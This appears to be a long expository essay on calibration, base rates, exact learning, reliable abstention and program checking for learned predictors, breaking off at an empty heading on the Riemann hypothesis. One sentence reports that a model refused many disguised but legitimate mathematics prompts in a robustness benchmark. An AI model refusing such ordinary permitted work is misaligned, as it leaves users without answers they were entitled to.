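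The confidence that language models report often needs recalibration. In Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues' *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance over 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its stated chances still helped to show which problems it was more likely to settle. It settled 4 of the 17 problems where it put its chance at 75% or more, about three times its success rate on the other 70, of which it settled 5. Recalibration could lower the stated chances and keep their ranking, although nine successes are few to calibrate with.

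Overconfidence also appears on easier tasks, and it varies between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, and Anthropic's was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

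A perfectly calibrated classifier can still give the wrong probability for a single input. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input. The property has probability 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. A classifier that scores every input 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all inputs have the property, but 0.5 is the wrong probability for both kinds.

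They split the average squared error of a score into three parts. With S for the score, C for the true frequency among inputs with that score, Q for the probability given everything known about the input, and Y for the outcome (1 or 0),

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

In the example the three terms are 0, 0.16 and 0.09. The first is miscalibration, which recalibration can remove. The second comes from giving different kinds of input the same score, and removing it requires a better score. The third remains even for someone who uses all the available information. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that the second kind of error does most harm when the score is close to the threshold at which the user's decision changes. If inputs with a score of 0.5 have different probabilities, but all of them are above a threshold of 0.2, ignoring the differences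 does no harm.

Combining calibrated scores can also break their calibration, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out. For each of the two independent classifiers above, 9% can be a calibrated score after a "yes". The average is also 9%, but 91% of the inputs that both classify as positive are actually positive. Averaging would be right if one classifier were a copy of the other, so the correct way to combine the scores depends on the correlation between the classifiers.

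### Probabilities and decisions

Whether to act on a probability of 9% depends on how much worse a missed positive is than a false alarm. If it is twenty times as bad, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%, so a single positive verdict is enough. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the same verdict is not enough.

In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues that a yes-or-no classifier makes the decision too early and on behalf of the wrong person. Whoever set its cut-off assumed how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives, and that ratio may be different for the user. Harrell wants forecasters to report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. Weather services do this when they report the chance of rain and let each listener decide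 whether to carry an umbrella. A probability also gives the chance of error. If a doctor decides not to treat a patient with a 10% probability of disease, there is a 10% chance that the decision is wrong. When the probability is in the middle range, the best choice may be to run another test, but a yes-or-no output hides that option.

Harrell makes an exception for tasks with a clear right answer and little noise, such as reading printed letters, where close calls are rare. A system that filters a billion messages also has to act without asking anyone, but its operator can still set the threshold from the probability and the costs. The costs can also determine how many models in a panel must approve an item. In Li and Hai's data, choosing that number according to the costs of the two kinds of mistake reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, and also allowing for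 correlated errors increased the reduction to about 16%.

Harrell's argument is convincing when users differ in how much each kind of error matters to them, but it requires calibrated probabilities. A mathematician who relied on ChatGPT's 61.7% to decide how to spend time would have done badly. A bare "yes" with well-measured error rates is more useful than an uncalibrated probability, because the user can work out how much weight to give it.

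### When the base rate moves

The base rate depends on the population, so it can change while the classifier and its error rates stay the same. With a likelihood ratio of 99, an input that gets a positive verdict has a 99% probability of having the property if half of all inputs have it. That probability falls to 50% at a base rate of 1 in 100, 9% at 1 in 1,000 and 1% at 1 in 10,000.

This matters in practice because developers often train on balanced data when the property is rare. Harrell warns that a classifier trained where half the cases are positive will not suit a population where one in 1,000 is. If only the base rate differs, developers can correct a calibrated score by multiplying its odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. A score of 0.99 on balanced data corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by 1 to 999 and dividing by 1 to 1 gives a probability of 9% again.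 For this reason, Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend keeping the share of positives, which describes the population, separate from the probability of seeing a given input within each class, which describes the data.

Someone still has to choose the right base rate, and there may be several candidates. Good gives the example of a person accused of a crime. The initial probability of guilt is much smaller if we treat the accused as a random inhabitant of the world than if we treat them as a resident of the village where the crime took place.

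### When the error rates move

Likelihood ratios also depend on the population, because detection and false-alarm rates are averages over it. For example, the 1% false-alarm rate could be an average over two equally common kinds of input, with rates of 0.1% and 1.9%. If the detection rate and base rate are the same for both, the probability after a positive verdict is about 50% for the first kind and 5% for the second. The 9% figure is correct for the two kinds combined, but too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

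Medical tests show differences of this kind. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) points out that medical writers often treat fixed error rates as part of a test's definition. These writers are assuming that nothing about a patient other than whether they have the disease affects the result.

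If the false-alarm rate in the running example doubles to 2%, the probability after a positive verdict falls from 9% to under 5%. If instead the detection rate falls from 99% to 90%, that probability stays above 8%, but the number of missed positives in a billion inputs rises from 10,000 to 100,000. Adjusting the prior can't correct for either change. The user needs new labelled cases from the new population, or some reason to think that the old rates still apply. Base rates and error rates can also change together. The article on the spectrum effect cites a review in which a test's specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) tended to fall as the disease became more common.

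A Bayesian can answer that all this is a reason to use more evidence. If error rates vary with the kind of input, the user should apply the rates for that kind. This is sound in principle, but narrower groups contain fewer labelled cases, so the estimated rates can be very poor.

### Error rates from few cases

*Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* (Flater, 2019), a technical note from the US standards agency NIST, examines the extreme case in which a test comes back positive only once in a whole sample, and that one case has the property. The naive estimate is that a positive result is always right, with an infinite likelihood ratio. A 95% confidence interval for the share of positive results that are right runs from 0.03 to 1.00. With only one positive result, the interval stays that wide however large the sample is, because negative results give no information about that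 share.

Spam filters run into this problem constantly, since any collection of emails contains many words that occur only once. Flater describes a filter called Bogofilter, which by default gives a word a spam score of 0.99 if it has appeared only once, in a spam message. Bogofilter let one spam message through because it treated words such as "medical" and "quote" as the strongest evidence, although they had appeared three times or fewer in training, and only in legitimate mail.

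Flater tried to fix this by computing a range for each word's likelihood ratio and using the value closest to 1, so that poorly supported evidence would have little effect. On a standard collection of emails, the new method was less accurate than the original. Evidently, treating each piece of evidence cautiously on its own discards too much when many weak pieces support the same conclusion.

The classifier in the running example has the same difficulty with its detection rate. A random sample of 10,000 inputs contains only about ten that have the property. Even if the classifier finds all ten, a 95% interval for its detection rate still extends down to 69%, and at that rate it would miss about 310,000 positives in a billion inputs. Developers can narrow the interval by collecting more positive cases, provided those cases resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. When they can't get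 enough, Flater advises that answering "unsure" is better than drawing a conclusion nobody knows to be unreliable.

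## The exact-learning view: some tasks need a correct answer on every input

The statistical and Bayesian views both accept that a learned predictor will sometimes be wrong. György and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this is the wrong standard when rules determine the right answer, as in arithmetic, logic or calculating an insurance payout from a policy's terms. One wrong step can invalidate a deduction, even if every other step is right. For such tasks, they want researchers to train models to be correct on every well-formed input.

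They also argue that developers of general-purpose systems already want this without saying so. These developers don't know what inputs users will bring. They train a model, find a benchmark where it does badly, add data and train again, which suggests that they want it to do well on any distribution. Since doing well on every distribution is the same as doing well on every input, György and colleagues replace the average loss with the worst one:

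L*(h) = sup over x in X of E[ℓ(h(x), y)].

Here ℓ is the loss, "sup" (supremum) means the largest value over all inputs, and the expectation is over the correct answers y to the input x, since there may be more than one. If each input has one correct answer and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then L* is 0 for a classifier that makes no mistakes and 1 for a classifier that is wrong on even one input, however rare that input is.

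### Learning from a teacher

The term "exact learning" comes from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), in which a learner puts questions to a teacher. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular input has the property. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether a proposed complete rule is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, an input that the rule classifies incorrectly. The learner may give only one final answer, and it has to be exactly right.

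Angluin's example is learning which poker hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a particular pair of twos beats a particular pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can reject that rule by returning the same two hands as a counterexample.

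One of Angluin's methods works well on the three-word spam filter, where the true rule is "free" and "prize". The learner starts with a rule that requires each word to be both present and absent, so no email counts as spam. The teacher returns a spam email, say one with all three words. The learner drops every requirement that this email violates, which leaves "free", "prize" and "invoice". The next counterexample has to be a spam email without "invoice", and dropping that word gives the true rule, which the teacher accepts on the third query. For a dictionary of n words, the method needs at most n + 2 queries, or 102 for 100 words. If a learner instead proposed the flawed rule "spam if it contains 'prize'", the teacher would return an email with "prize" but not "free", the kind that was missing from the 200 training emails.

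Other classes are much harder to learn exactly. Suppose the property belongs to a single 100-bit string, and the learner may propose only single strings. Each wrong guess may rule out only that string, so the learner could need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 queries. The PAC bound shows that about 7,600 random examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. The number of queries also depends on what the learner may propose. If it can propose "no string has the property", the counterexample is the string it was looking for.

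Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries reliably, and suggested testing each proposal on random examples instead. For the same 1% error and 99.9% confidence, the first proposal must be correct on about 760 examples, and each later one on about 70 more than the last. Testing this way turns an exact learner into a PAC learner, because a proposal can pass the test and still be wrong on rare inputs.

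### Two rules that random examples rarely separate

György and colleagues illustrate how much harder exactness can be when the examples are random. In their illustration, each input has 100 bits. The first 50 encode a number L, and the last 50 encode a number R. Two possible rules are "L is at least R" and "L is greater than R". Both are simple (each compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold), and both give "yes" about half the time. They differ only when L equals R, which happens on 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion.

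Suppose a learner receives n inputs drawn uniformly at random and labelled by one of the two rules.

1. Let p = 2⁻⁵⁰ be the probability that a random input has L = R. The probability that no such input is in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np.
2. If n is at most 2⁴⁹, then np is at most 1/2, so the sample contains no tie with probability at least 1/2.
3. Without a tie, both rules produce the same labels. The learner therefore outputs the same function whichever rule is the true one, and that function is wrong for at least one of them.
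4. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

The number 2⁴⁹ is about 563 trillion, so a learner receiving a million examples a second would need about 18 years to see that many. The general theorem replaces p with the smallest probability that any two functions in the hypothesis class disagree on a random input.

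A learner that picks the wrong rule still does very well by the statistical standard, because its error rate is only 2⁻⁵⁰. But ties can be far more common in use than in training. For example, a program that checks whether customers are at least 18 will process many who are exactly 18.

György and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theorem. It shows that every learner fails on one of the two rules, but a learner that always outputs "L is at least R" succeeds on that rule without any data. They close the gap for learners with certain symmetries. If you reorder the input bits in all the training data of a standard multilayer network, training gives the same function with its inputs reordered. If you flip all the labels, and the initial weights are suitably random, the predictions flip too. Swapping L and R and then flipping the labels turns "L is at least R" into "L is greater than R" and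 leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. The network therefore fails equally often on both rules, with probability at least 1/4 on each.

A similar result holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. They do distinguish between positions in the input, but they start training with no preference between the symbols 0 and 1, and exchanging these symbols also reverses the comparison. A learner without built-in preferences has to rule out more alternatives, and György and colleagues think learning from natural language may require many such symmetries.

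### Chosen examples

One labelled example with L = R distinguishes the two rules, if someone includes it. A *teaching set* is a set of examples chosen to lead a particular learner to a particular rule. György and colleagues prove that every linear classifier on d bits has a teaching set of at most 2d + 2 examples (202 for 100 bits) from which a maximum-margin classifier recovers the rule exactly. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so only those examples matter, and d + 1 pairs of them are enough to fix the boundary.

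However, whoever chooses the examples has to know the rule already, and the set works for only one learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network given the same 202 examples would do very badly. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. In their simulations, gradient descent, the usual training method, also converged very slowly on a good teaching set. They cite a transformer that started with weights that solved a logic task exactly, but no longer did so after further training on the task.

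Showing a learner the intermediate steps can help. György and colleagues trained a small transformer on logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Earlier networks, trained without the steps, were almost perfect on puzzles from the generator used in training, but not on puzzles from another generator. The new network, trained with the steps written out, solved essentially every puzzle from its own generator and 99.9% of those from the other, which is still not exact.

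### Exact arithmetic from short traces

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL, taught small networks exact rules for arithmetic by training them on individual steps. The network works on a grid, and at each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It learns from traces of a hand-written program that does schoolbook arithmetic. A trace records what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. The group used traces because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, a limit that traces of actions avoid.

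| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The best networks passed at all these lengths. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, because an older network, the Neural GPU, had done well on long random numbers but failed on patterned ones. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the network had to get every one right. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 traces to run any program written in a simple code on the grid. It passed its tests on five programs outside its training data.

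Not every training run succeeded, and nobody yet knows why the successful networks learned rules that keep working on long inputs when their training data did not force them to. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty controller for binary addition by hand. It reproduces every possible trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It has 14 internal states, only three more than the correct program, so the correct rule is not much simpler than the faulty one.

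For this reason they used proofs as well as tests. They extracted a finite table of states and moves from the trained networks, either by grouping internal states that lay close together or, in a second type of network, by keeping only the most probable move from each state. For eight of these extracted controllers, covering the four arithmetic tasks and the program-running task, proofs show that the controller takes the same steps as the hand-written program on every valid input, however long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. For one of the binary addition controllers, a checking program confirms 50 transitions, and an induction over the steps extends the result to numbers of any length.

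These proofs are about the extracted controllers. Extending them to the trained networks requires a further assumption, which depends on how the controller was extracted. For controllers found by grouping states, the assumption is that no further run of the network would change the table. For the second type of network, it is that the internal state stays within a fixed small distance of the state it represents, on every input and for runs of any length. The experiments support both assumptions but don't prove them. In one case, the table stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. Someone who needs the guarantee can run the extracted controller instead of the network.

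The result shows that ordinary gradient training can find a rule that is right on every input. But the procedures it learned were ones people had already programmed, and the inputs were symbols laid out neatly on a grid. György and colleagues want learning systems mainly because real problems are stated in natural language, and no one has yet achieved exact learning on such problems.

### Is exactness needed, and is it possible?

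György and colleagues argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable when a system acts on its own and the result could be catastrophic. A flawless system would also spare its designers from deciding which failures to tolerate. Ordinary training keeps removing embarrassing mistakes, and they accept that it might one day leave too few to matter in practice.

This is a good reason to want the whole system to be right, but it doesn't follow that the learned part must be. In a chess program or a formal theorem prover, learning can guide a search while fixed rules guarantee the result, so bad guidance only slows the search. György and colleagues agree, but point out that a problem stated in ordinary language first has to be translated into symbols, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't help the user. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of problems correctly when they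 resembled its training data and 46% when they did not.

György and colleagues concede that exactness is impossible for perceptual tasks such as image recognition, and they limit their claim to well-formed reasoning problems. They hold that there is no dispute about the right answer once a problem is specific enough, but they admit that problems in natural language are rarely fully specific. Deciding which problems are well formed is therefore easy for addition but harder for questions in ordinary language. Somebody would have to decide which tax questions are well formed before anyone could claim that a system answers every such question correctly.

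### The model failures cited in 2025

György and colleagues supported their position with a list of simple tasks, including planning, on which language models failed. Newer models have made much of that evidence out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models 360 newly generated planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best specialised planner and none for GPT-3.5. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced the meaningful names. On PlanBench, an older and easier test, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash without outside help.

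In travel planning, György and colleagues cited a success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4. *TriFlow* (2025), a system built around GPT-4o, reached 91.1% on the validation set of what appears to be the same benchmark. On a newer test, *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. Most of its failures came from not meeting the traveller's needs, some of which were only implied, so this result is weak evidence about deduction.

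The list also included simple ciphers and swapping articles with the words before them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on such tasks, but its accuracy on one kind of cipher still ranged from 47% when the hidden message was improbable text to 92% when it was probable.

Some more recent models cope well with odd wording. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, and told the models how to undo each disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Models with downloadable weights did worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54%. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that, on elementary word problems like those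 György and colleagues cited, small changes that preserved a problem's structure caused large swings in accuracy for models trained on other models' outputs.

György and colleagues expected newer models to fix many of the reported failures, and predicted that people would keep finding new ones, which they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home to get their car washed. Models from Google and DeepSeek recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. This is a failure of common sense, though, whereas György and colleagues' claim is about deduction.

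Arithmetic is a better test of that claim. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) looks for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. Without tools or written working, GPT-5.2 multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, but it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 (it is 10,414). It also misjudged whether 11000 contains an even number of ones. Sato calls the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes its "zero-error horizon". Checking all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 establishes strong prediction on a small domain, but only for one fixed wording of the question.

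Models with the same accuracy can differ in this horizon. Two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but one made its first mistake at size 34 and the other at 43. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the strongest models it tested stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, and that every model failed at 15 digits. A model with a calculator could avoid such errors, but Sato notes that it may still not use the calculator or may mishandle the result.

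The old failures are therefore poor evidence that statistically trained models can't reason deductively, especially now that one of these models has written correct proofs about arithmetic on numbers of any length. The comparison theorem doesn't depend on those failures, and it rules out reliable exact learning from too few random examples. But it doesn't prove György and colleagues' claim that general intelligence requires exact learning. People make mistakes in long multiplication too, and they catch many of them by checking their work.

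## The checking view: let the predictor err, and check or withhold its answers

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 2,491 takes a search, but checking 47 × 53 takes one multiplication. A predictor's mistakes therefore don't have to reach the user. A learner can withhold answers that the data leave open. For some predicates, a program can work out the right answer from the predictor's outputs on other inputs. Sometimes a separate checker can test each answer before anyone uses it.

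### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed "reliable and probably useful" learning. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) defines it as learning in which the learner never makes an error but may output "I don't know". Because a learner could avoid all errors by always abstaining, the definition also requires that, with high probability, it abstain on only a small fraction of inputs. The fraction it answers is its *coverage*.

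Such a learner keeps every function in its hypothesis class that fits all the examples. Given a new input, the learner answers if all these functions agree and abstains if they don't. If the target is in the class, it is one of the functions the learner has kept, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

For the three-word spam filter, suppose the 200 training emails include every combination of words except "prize" without "free". Only two conjunctions, "free and prize" and "prize" alone, fit these emails. They give different results only for emails that contain "prize" without "free", so the learner abstains on those, which are 1% of the mail, and classifies the rest correctly. At the company that runs prize draws, it abstains on 40% of the mail and still makes no mistakes.

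No learner that is never wrong can answer more often than one that answers whenever all the functions that fit the data agree. If two of these functions disagree on an input, either could be the target, so any answer might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits this optimality result to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who studied the method in 2010 as "perfect selective classification". Complexity theorists have a similar notion, the errorless heuristic, which is an algorithm that gives the right answer on most inputs and reports failure on the rest.

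The guarantee fails if the target is outside the class. Suppose that emails with "free" and "invoice" are also spam, with or without "prize", and that the sample contained no such emails without "prize". No conjunction expresses the combined rule. Both surviving conjunctions classify an email with "free" and "invoice" but not "prize" as "not spam", so the learner gives a unanimous wrong answer.

Developers more often make a classifier abstain when its confidence score is below a cut-off. This usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it does not guarantee that any single answer is correct, because classifiers also give wrong answers with high confidence scores.

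### How often the learner has to abstain

For some classes, a reliable learner rarely has to abstain. Suppose the property holds when a number is above an unknown threshold. The learner remembers the largest number known to lack the property and the smallest number known to have it, and it abstains only between them. After n random examples, the next input falls in that gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier number on its side. At most two of the n + 1 numbers can be the closest on their side, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/(n + 1). Adding up these probabilities gives fewer than 30 abstentions on average in the first million inputs.

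For other classes, a learner that may never be wrong can answer almost nothing. Suppose the property belongs to a single unknown 100-bit string. Until that string turns up, every unseen string could be the one, so the learner has to abstain on all of them. Yet a program that always answers "no" would have an error rate of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution.

The *star number* separates these cases. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one central function and, for each input in the set, another function that differs from the central one on that input and on no other in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and very large for single strings. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), a learner that is never wrong can ensure that the share of T random inputs it abstains on shrinks as T grows, whatever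 their distribution, only if the star number is finite. It then needs at most about the star number times log T abstentions.

Even a class as ordinary as rectangles can be hard to learn without errors. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result by Jyrki Kivinen that this takes exponentially many examples, even when the inputs are uniform. One reason is that in 30 dimensions, a box half as wide as the space in every direction fills only about a billionth of it. A sample of a million points will almost certainly miss the box. A tiny box around any new point is then still consistent with the data, so the learner can never safely answer "no".

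### Test inputs from anywhere

Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors in exchange for fewer abstentions. They also let test inputs come from any distribution Q, even one different from the training distribution P, as long as the target predicate stays the same. Their example is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. The learner receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

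Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the hypothesis class for a function that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again using the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds no such function.

If h is the flawed rule "spam if it contains 'prize'", and the test emails come from the prize-draw company, the search finds the rule "free and prize". This rule fits the same training data but disagrees with h on 40% of the test emails, so Rejectron rejects those emails. A disagreement about one 100-bit string leads to a rejection only if that string makes up more than ε of the test inputs. A mistake about a rarer string adds little to the error rate.

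The proof that errors are rare is by contradiction. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, counting only those it answers, the target itself would agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it on more than ε of the test inputs, so the search would not have stopped. Rejections are also rare for inputs from P. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and it runs for at most 1/ε rounds, which keeps the rejection rule simple enough for a PAC-style argument.

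The bounds use the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With n training examples and n test inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At most a fraction 2ε* of inputs from Q get a wrong answer, and the learner rejects at most a fraction ε* of inputs from P, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

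For conjunctions over 100 words, d is 100. With δ = 0.001 and 100 million examples of each kind, ε* is about 1.2%. By the PAC formula, only about 11,700 examples were needed for a 1% error rate on inputs from the same source. Loose constants explain some of that gap, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every d, there is a class and a pair of distributions for which every learner's expected errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). Halving that total therefore takes four times as much data, while in the ordinary setting roughly twice as much is enough.

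The theorem limits rejections only for inputs from P. Under Q, the rejection rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If the two distributions don't overlap, the learner may reject every input from Q. Rejections can therefore fall mostly on people missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial programs that classify gender from photographs and do badly on dark-skinned faces. They advise against using their method there, because unbalanced rejections can also be harmful. They recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

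The method also needs its test inputs in a batch, whereas a mail server must handle each email as it arrives. If an adversary controls the whole stream, no algorithm can learn even intervals on a line. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* therefore introduced a compromise in which some inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts others without marking them. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts against it only when the input is one of the random draws.

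*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) summarizes later results on this setting. A learner that is given the distribution can keep both its mistakes and its abstentions low. If the learner isn't given the distribution, then for some classes of VC dimension 1, every algorithm makes at least on the order of √T mistakes or √T abstentions over T inputs. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000.

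Earlier guarantees mostly required every label to fit one function in the class. Montasser gives the first general guarantee for arbitrary labels. The algorithm uses *brackets*, pairs of functions that enclose a possible rule from below and above. A bracket answers where its two functions agree and abstains where they differ. The algorithm picks brackets at random and lowers the weight of those that give wrong answers. Over T inputs, its abstentions on random inputs and its mistakes beyond those of the best function in the class can both grow as slowly as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class. For a million inputs, T^(2/3) is 10,000. This guarantee is much weaker than Rivest and Sloan's, but it still holds when the target is outside the class.

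### Correcting an answer by asking about other inputs

Abstaining removes doubtful answers but doesn't improve them. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how, for some predicates, a program can recover the right answer even on an input where the predictor is always wrong.

Their simplest case is a linear function f over bits, which outputs 1 if the number of ones at certain fixed positions in a string is odd, and 0 otherwise. If we add strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all strings x and r. Suppose a predictor P for f is wrong on 1% of strings, and a user wants to know f(x) for one particular x.

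1. Draw a string r uniformly at random.
2. Compute P(x + r) − P(r). If both outputs of P are right, this equals f(x).
3. Repeat with fresh random strings, 11 times in all, and take the majority result.

The string r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the strings. P is therefore wrong on each of them with probability 1%, and a trial fails with probability at most 2%. The vote is wrong only if at least six of the 11 trials fail, which has a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

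This figure holds for every x, because the randomness comes from the user's choice of r. The user can also draw 77 strings once and reuse them for every input. For 100-bit inputs, the probability that the resulting vote is wrong on even one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is below one in a trillion. This gives very nearly strong prediction from a predictor with a 1% error rate.

Someone who knows that f is linear has little need for the vote, however, because they could correct P on the 100 strings that contain a single 1 and work out the whole function from those values. The method behind the vote, known as random self-reduction, is more useful when no fast way to compute the function is known. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, on which some cryptography depends. The task is to find x from gˣ in modular arithmetic, where g and gˣ are public. Multiplying gˣ by gʳ for a random r gives a random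 instance of the same problem, and subtracting r from the answer to that instance gives x. A predictor that solved 99% of instances could therefore be used to solve all of them. A predictor that solved only 1% would also work, after about 100 attempts on average, because the user can check each candidate for x by raising g to that power.

Most learned predicates have no such structure. The spam rule "free and prize" isn't linear. For an email that contains both words, P(x + r) − P(r) gives the wrong answer for half of all r, even when the predictor P is perfect. For an unwritten rule, such as what counts as a cat picture, nobody knows an equation that links the answer on one input to the answers on random others, and adding random bits to a photograph produces noise.

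Developers use a method that looks similar when they crop or rotate a photograph several times and take a vote among the classifier's answers. But the altered photographs all resemble the original, so the classifier may be wrong on every one of them. The guarantee for linear functions requires that the distribution of the inputs P receives not depend on x. It also requires P's error rate to be low under the uniform distribution, so a low error rate on the strings that arrive in a mailbox would not be enough.

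### Checking each answer

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking in the late 1980s. Their checker examines one input and the program's output on it, and almost certainly reports a fault if the output is wrong. It doesn't establish that the program is right on every input.

Rūsiņš Freivalds invented a particularly fast check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose an unreliable program multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and outputs C. The checker picks a random list v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, the results differ with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 independent lists all fail to reveal the error is below one in 900,000. Each comparison takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

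In the general theory, a *prover* supplies an answer with supporting evidence, and a *verifier* accepts or rejects it. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) states the two usual requirements. Completeness means the prover can get a true statement accepted, and soundness means no prover can get a false one accepted. (Many verifiers are randomised, so their soundness allows a tiny probability of error.) A checking system therefore needs a reliable verifier but can use any prover.

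Amit and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which are trained to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. Suppose a model computes greatest common divisors. For 1,071 and 462, it can output 21 together with the multipliers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 21. If the model outputs 7 instead, no whole-number multipliers will satisfy the verifier.

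*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that Amit and colleagues require soundness against every prover but measure how often the model convinces the verifier over a distribution of inputs. So the strong guarantee covers whether an accepted answer is right, while the weak one covers how often the user gets an answer. If the model fails to convince the verifier on rare inputs, those inputs go unanswered. The loss can be large, since requiring a valid witness from GPT-5 would have discarded more than half of its correct "non-terminating" answers.

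Someone also has to build the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and it learns its verifiers instead. A learned verifier can make mistakes, as can a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A tired reviewer or a second language model doesn't do that, so approval from either is evidence to be weighed as a Bayesian would.

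### The Riemann hypothesis

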